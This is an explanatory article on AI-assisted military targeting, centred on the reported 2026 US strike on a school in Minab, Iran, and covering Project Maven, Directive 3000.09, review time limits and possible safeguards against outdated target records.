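Utah's draft law would not count a check as meaningful review if the clinician had too little time to do it properly. Officers who approve air strikes can also have too little time. On 28 February 2026, the first day of a war between the United States and Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military was using AI to plan attacks that day, and people still approved the targets. The AI's role in this strike is unresolved.

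### From sensor data to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software search drone video for people and vehicles. Google worked on it until 2018 and withdrew after protests. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) distinguishes the programme's computer vision, which detects objects in images and video, from the Maven Smart System, a program from the data company Palantir that shows information from many sources on one screen.

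The Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications. It can also identify the unit best placed to attack a target and propose a direction of attack and a munition, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the system's click-and-drag interface cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

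Under US military doctrine, a planned strike goes through roughly these steps:

1. Analysts build a record of the site, with its location, its use and the evidence for both.
2. Intelligence staff vet the record, which means judging whether the evidence is sound.
3. Planners and lawyers decide whether the site is a lawful target and compare it with a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools.
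4. Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the attack would harm.
5. A commander approves the strike.
6. A unit fires, and analysts assess the damage.

Software like Maven mostly speeds up the first and fourth steps, while people make the judgements in between and give the final approval. An error in the original record affects every later step. If the record describes a school as a naval building, for example, the estimate of civilian harm will be wrong because it will be based on sailors being inside.

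Some attacks leave no time for this sequence. Shabibi recounts a 2019 American raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. A person had to decide who was in it, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor, the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

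### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department's main policy on weapons that can choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last reissued in 2023. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People often describe the directive as requiring a "human in the loop", but it does not contain that phrase.

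Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. Operators don't have to be in constant control, but they must follow the laws of war and the weapon's safety rules.

The directive also requires senior officials to review some weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

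| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Is a senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon and can stop it | Yes, except for certain defences against objects such as incoming missiles |
| Autonomous | Switches on the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming |

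Semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to human-in-the-loop review, and operator-supervised weapons to human-on-the-loop supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or mines.

Testing has to be realistic and include opponents who adapt, so it overlaps with red-team testing. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. If its behaviour changes, for instance because its software has learned from new data, the military has to test it again.

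None of this would necessarily have applied to the decision to attack the school. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies to a target that people selected beforehand, so it fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. Maven does not fire weapons at all, so the military could comply fully with the directive and still hit a school because of a bad target record. Just Security notes that it is unclear how the policy treats AI that proposes plans to commanders.

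Even a sound approval can go out of date. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The operator approved an attack on the formation, so it is uncertain whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks.

In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, as part of a push to speed up military use of AI. During the review, Just Security argued for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite. A new version that covered only weapons would leave the same gap for planning software.

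### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once been inside the compound, but a wall separated the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The Washington Post (2026) found that the school gained separate entrances in 2015 or early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Air Force Times reported that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

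Reported death tolls range from 156 to more than 175. Most accounts agree that about 120 of the dead were children, and the rest were mainly teachers and parents. Livingstone gives a total of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. A July letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026) gives a total of at least 175 and says that, if true, this would be the most civilians harmed in a single US military incident since 1991. Early totals changed as recovery teams identified remains.

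The United States has not accepted responsibility, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike, and that the school building was the intended point of impact.

The Pentagon's inquiry has moved slowly. Investigators submitted a version of their findings in April, according to lawmakers. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an error. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November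 elections. In November, the Pentagon was still calling the investigation ongoing.

Bloomberg published the fullest account of the unpublished review on 18 September. Officials told its reporters that the strike was a "cascade of preventable failures", citing gaps in the information about the site, cuts in the staff who protect civilians and overreliance on AI. They also said President Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets.

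These claims do not all have the same support:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Video, satellite images and several independent investigations; no US admission |
| The building had visibly been a school for years | Satellite images and the school's own website |
| The target record was out of date | Anonymous officials describing the inquiry to several news organisations |
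| An analyst noted the change in 2019, but the note did not reach the planners | News reports of what investigators found |
| The military had cut its civilian-protection staff | A Pentagon watchdog, senators and officials |
| Those cuts contributed to the strike | Anonymous officials' judgement |
| Overreliance on AI contributed to the strike | Anonymous officials' judgement, which other anonymous sources dispute |

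### What the AI may have contributed

Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI for the error. Bloomberg's sources do not necessarily contradict them, because relying too heavily on a tool is also a human failure. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators examined whether AI models or other data programs were at fault.

Accounts of the software's general role are hard to reconcile. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times writes that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts could be true if the software mostly picked and ranked sites from lists that people had already compiled.

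Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, summarising The Washington Post, reports that hundreds of locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war. It is unclear whether the school was one of them or had been on a list since the time it was part of the naval compound.

Each possibility would call for a different fix. If planners took the school directly from an old list, AI may have had nothing to do with the choice, and the military needs to clean up its lists. If Maven moved an old entry into the day's plan faster than anyone could recheck it, the main problem was speed. If the software ranked the school highly as a military site, its developers also need to find out why. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and no public answer has settled the question.

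### Why final approval could not catch an old record

A commander who approves a target normally sees a summary of what the military knows about it. If that summary describes a naval building in a naval compound, nothing in it looks wrong. According to Semafor, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the Minab target unless they compared old and new satellite pictures.

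Even an attentive and sceptical officer could have approved the strike on the school, because the evidence against it was not in front of them. The radiologists who showed automation bias, by contrast, could see the mammogram and still followed wrong advice.

Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 50 errors. Thirty are visible in the file, such as coordinates that don't match the address. The other 20 are old records of buildings that have since changed use. Suppose also that reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors they can see. All these figures are invented.

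| Check | Visible errors left | Old records left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| One reviewer reads the file | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Two reviewers read the same file | 0.3 | 20 | About 20 |
| One reviewer, plus a recent photograph that reveals three-quarters of the changes | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The second reviewer adds almost nothing, because both depend on the same file. A photograph helps because it is a separate source.

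The US military had already made this mistake without AI in May 1999, when an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away, but its officers worked out the wrong location. The databases that should have revealed the error still showed the embassy at the address it had left about three years before. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that reviewers had checked the target against information copied from the original target sheet, which he called a "circular process". One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

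### How pace limits review

In 2024 Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that an American targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Neither is long enough to order a new satellite image and compare it with an old one, so the officer has to rely on earlier checks either way.

Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom an AI system had marked as a militant, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed this and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

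Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Faster tools need not reduce review, because an analyst who saves an hour of searching by using AI could spend that hour checking. The effect depends on whether commanders use the saved time to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

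Properly checking 1,000 targets would take about 500 hours if an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare old and new pictures of each site. Fifty analysts could do this in one ten-hour day, and ten analysts could do it in five. That would be impossible in the middle of a battle, but the United States chose when this war would start and had been preparing targets in Iran for years. The lack of time on the first day was at least partly a result of its own decisions. Lack of time would be a better excuse for an attack on a missile launcher that was about to move.

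### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, has made the most direct attempt to measure AI's effect on civilians. In November 2026 it published Shabibi's analysis of American strikes in Somalia, where Maven was introduced in December 2017. Somalia is a natural place to look for an early effect because developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country.

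The underlying records, described in Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, cover 302 declared American actions since 2007 and 99 alleged incidents of civilian harm, with an estimated 91 to 167 civilian deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019.

The analysis compares harm to civilians before and after Maven's introduction. Its headline finding is that harm increased. The subtitle's claim, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, is weaker but much easier to defend, because Maven was not the only thing that changed.

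The most obvious rival explanation is a change in the rules. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions on strikes. Looser rules could have increased civilian deaths even without AI. The number of strikes also rose, from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019 by the military's count. That increase alone would have raised the number of deaths by 80 per cent if deaths per strike had stayed the same.

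There were too few strikes in the nine months under the new rules before Maven arrived for a comparison with the later period to separate the two causes well. If one strike in ten harmed civilians, the roughly 30 strikes in those nine months would include about three such cases, and a doubling of the rate afterwards could easily be due to chance.

Casualty counts also depend on who does the counting. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command tracked seven reports in the first half of 2019 alleging that attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year. Airwars counts local reports that the military rejects, and some of those may be wrong. More thorough monitoring after 2017 could also make harm appear to rise.

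The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to treat every later strike as AI-assisted. If only a third of them were, any effect, in either direction, would appear only a third as large. The Pentagon could compare assisted and unassisted strikes on similar targets and publish the results, which would measure the effect far better than Airwars can.

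### The case that AI makes strikes more precise

Supporters of military AI argue that a commander with more information will make fewer mistakes. Software can watch every video feed without tiring and notice a vehicle or a crowd that a busy analyst misses. People also make terrible mistakes without AI, as the Belgrade bombing shows, so it is fairer to compare AI with ordinary targeting than with perfection.

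The argument is plausible, but most of the public evidence for it concerns speed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting operation that had employed roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a large saving of labour, but it does not show how many of the targets were correct.

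Manson's 2024 report found that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Computer vision has improved since then, so current software may do much better, but the military has not published a newer comparison. It also withheld most of the results of its medical chatbot tests.

"Precision" can also mean either hitting the aim point or choosing the right target. A precise weapon lands where its operators aim it, but they may have aimed it at the wrong building. At Minab, the weapon seems to have worked as designed. If 50 of 1,000 missiles missed their aim point and another 20 were aimed at the wrong place, perfect guidance would eliminate the 50 misses but make the other 20 hit the wrong buildings more reliably.

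The first strikes that the US military publicly linked to Maven took place in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Airwars notes that local reports put civilian deaths at up to three, and that the Defense Department later admitted to one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. Without a comparison, one death in a large series of strikes doesn't show whether Maven made them safer or more dangerous.

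### Checks that might have worked

CNN reported in July that military systems had warned users that the information about the target was outdated, and that the users ignored the warnings. If this is right, planners could already see that the record was old, and putting a date on every piece of evidence would not have helped. Knight Capital's staff similarly failed to act on 97 emails about the fault in their trading system. The two cases are good evidence that optional warnings can fail. A stronger safeguard would be software that blocks a target from being sent for approval until someone has confirmed its use from a recent source. No one has measured how well such a limit would work in targeting, and it would delay attacks on some real military sites.

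Independent verification has better support. Journalists and human rights researchers identified the school from commercial satellite images and its website within days, so the information was easy to find. They knew where to look, though, which made their task easier than checking 1,000 sites. The laws of war also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions.

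The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had already flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the databases were not connected and nobody involved in the strike saw the note. Schwartz reports in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* that investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data reached the planners or why nobody rechecked it. Connecting the databases would be a cheap fix, and if the account is accurate, that alone might have prevented the strike.

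A no-strike list could have stopped the Minab strike only if the school was on it and software compared every target with it. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, although the hospital was on the no-strike list. The military's investigation found that the crew had taken off without the list loaded, and that headquarters staff failed to notice that the target's coordinates matched the hospital's.

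Civilian-harm specialists, whose job is to look for civilians near a target, might have found the school, but the military had cut their numbers sharply before the war. A letter from Senator Luján's office (2026) cites reports that the Pentagon removed such specialists from the teams that develop targets and cut the group at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and officials say it may not investigate major incidents such as Minab (The Intercept, 2026). The Pentagon's watchdog found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures against civilian harm (The Intercept, *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*, 2026).

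The cuts are well documented, but their effect on this strike is harder to judge. At 30 minutes per site, one specialist would need 500 hours to check 1,000 targets, and so could have examined only a small share of them. Even the original ten would have needed to start days in advance or begin with the oldest records. Nobody has published a comparison of errors in target lists with and without such specialists. The military could make this comparison by planting outdated records in an exercise and counting how many each team finds.

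American forces may also have had a chance to limit the damage after the first hit. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, argues that they could have reconsidered the target once Iranian media reported the attack on the school, before they struck the area again. Someone would have needed to watch for such reports and have the authority to halt the remaining strikes.

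Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The command has released no results. An AI that compares recent photographs with the target record could plausibly find a new wall or a playground, and could do so for thousands of sites. But if it only checks whether the military's databases agree, it will approve an outdated record that they all share.
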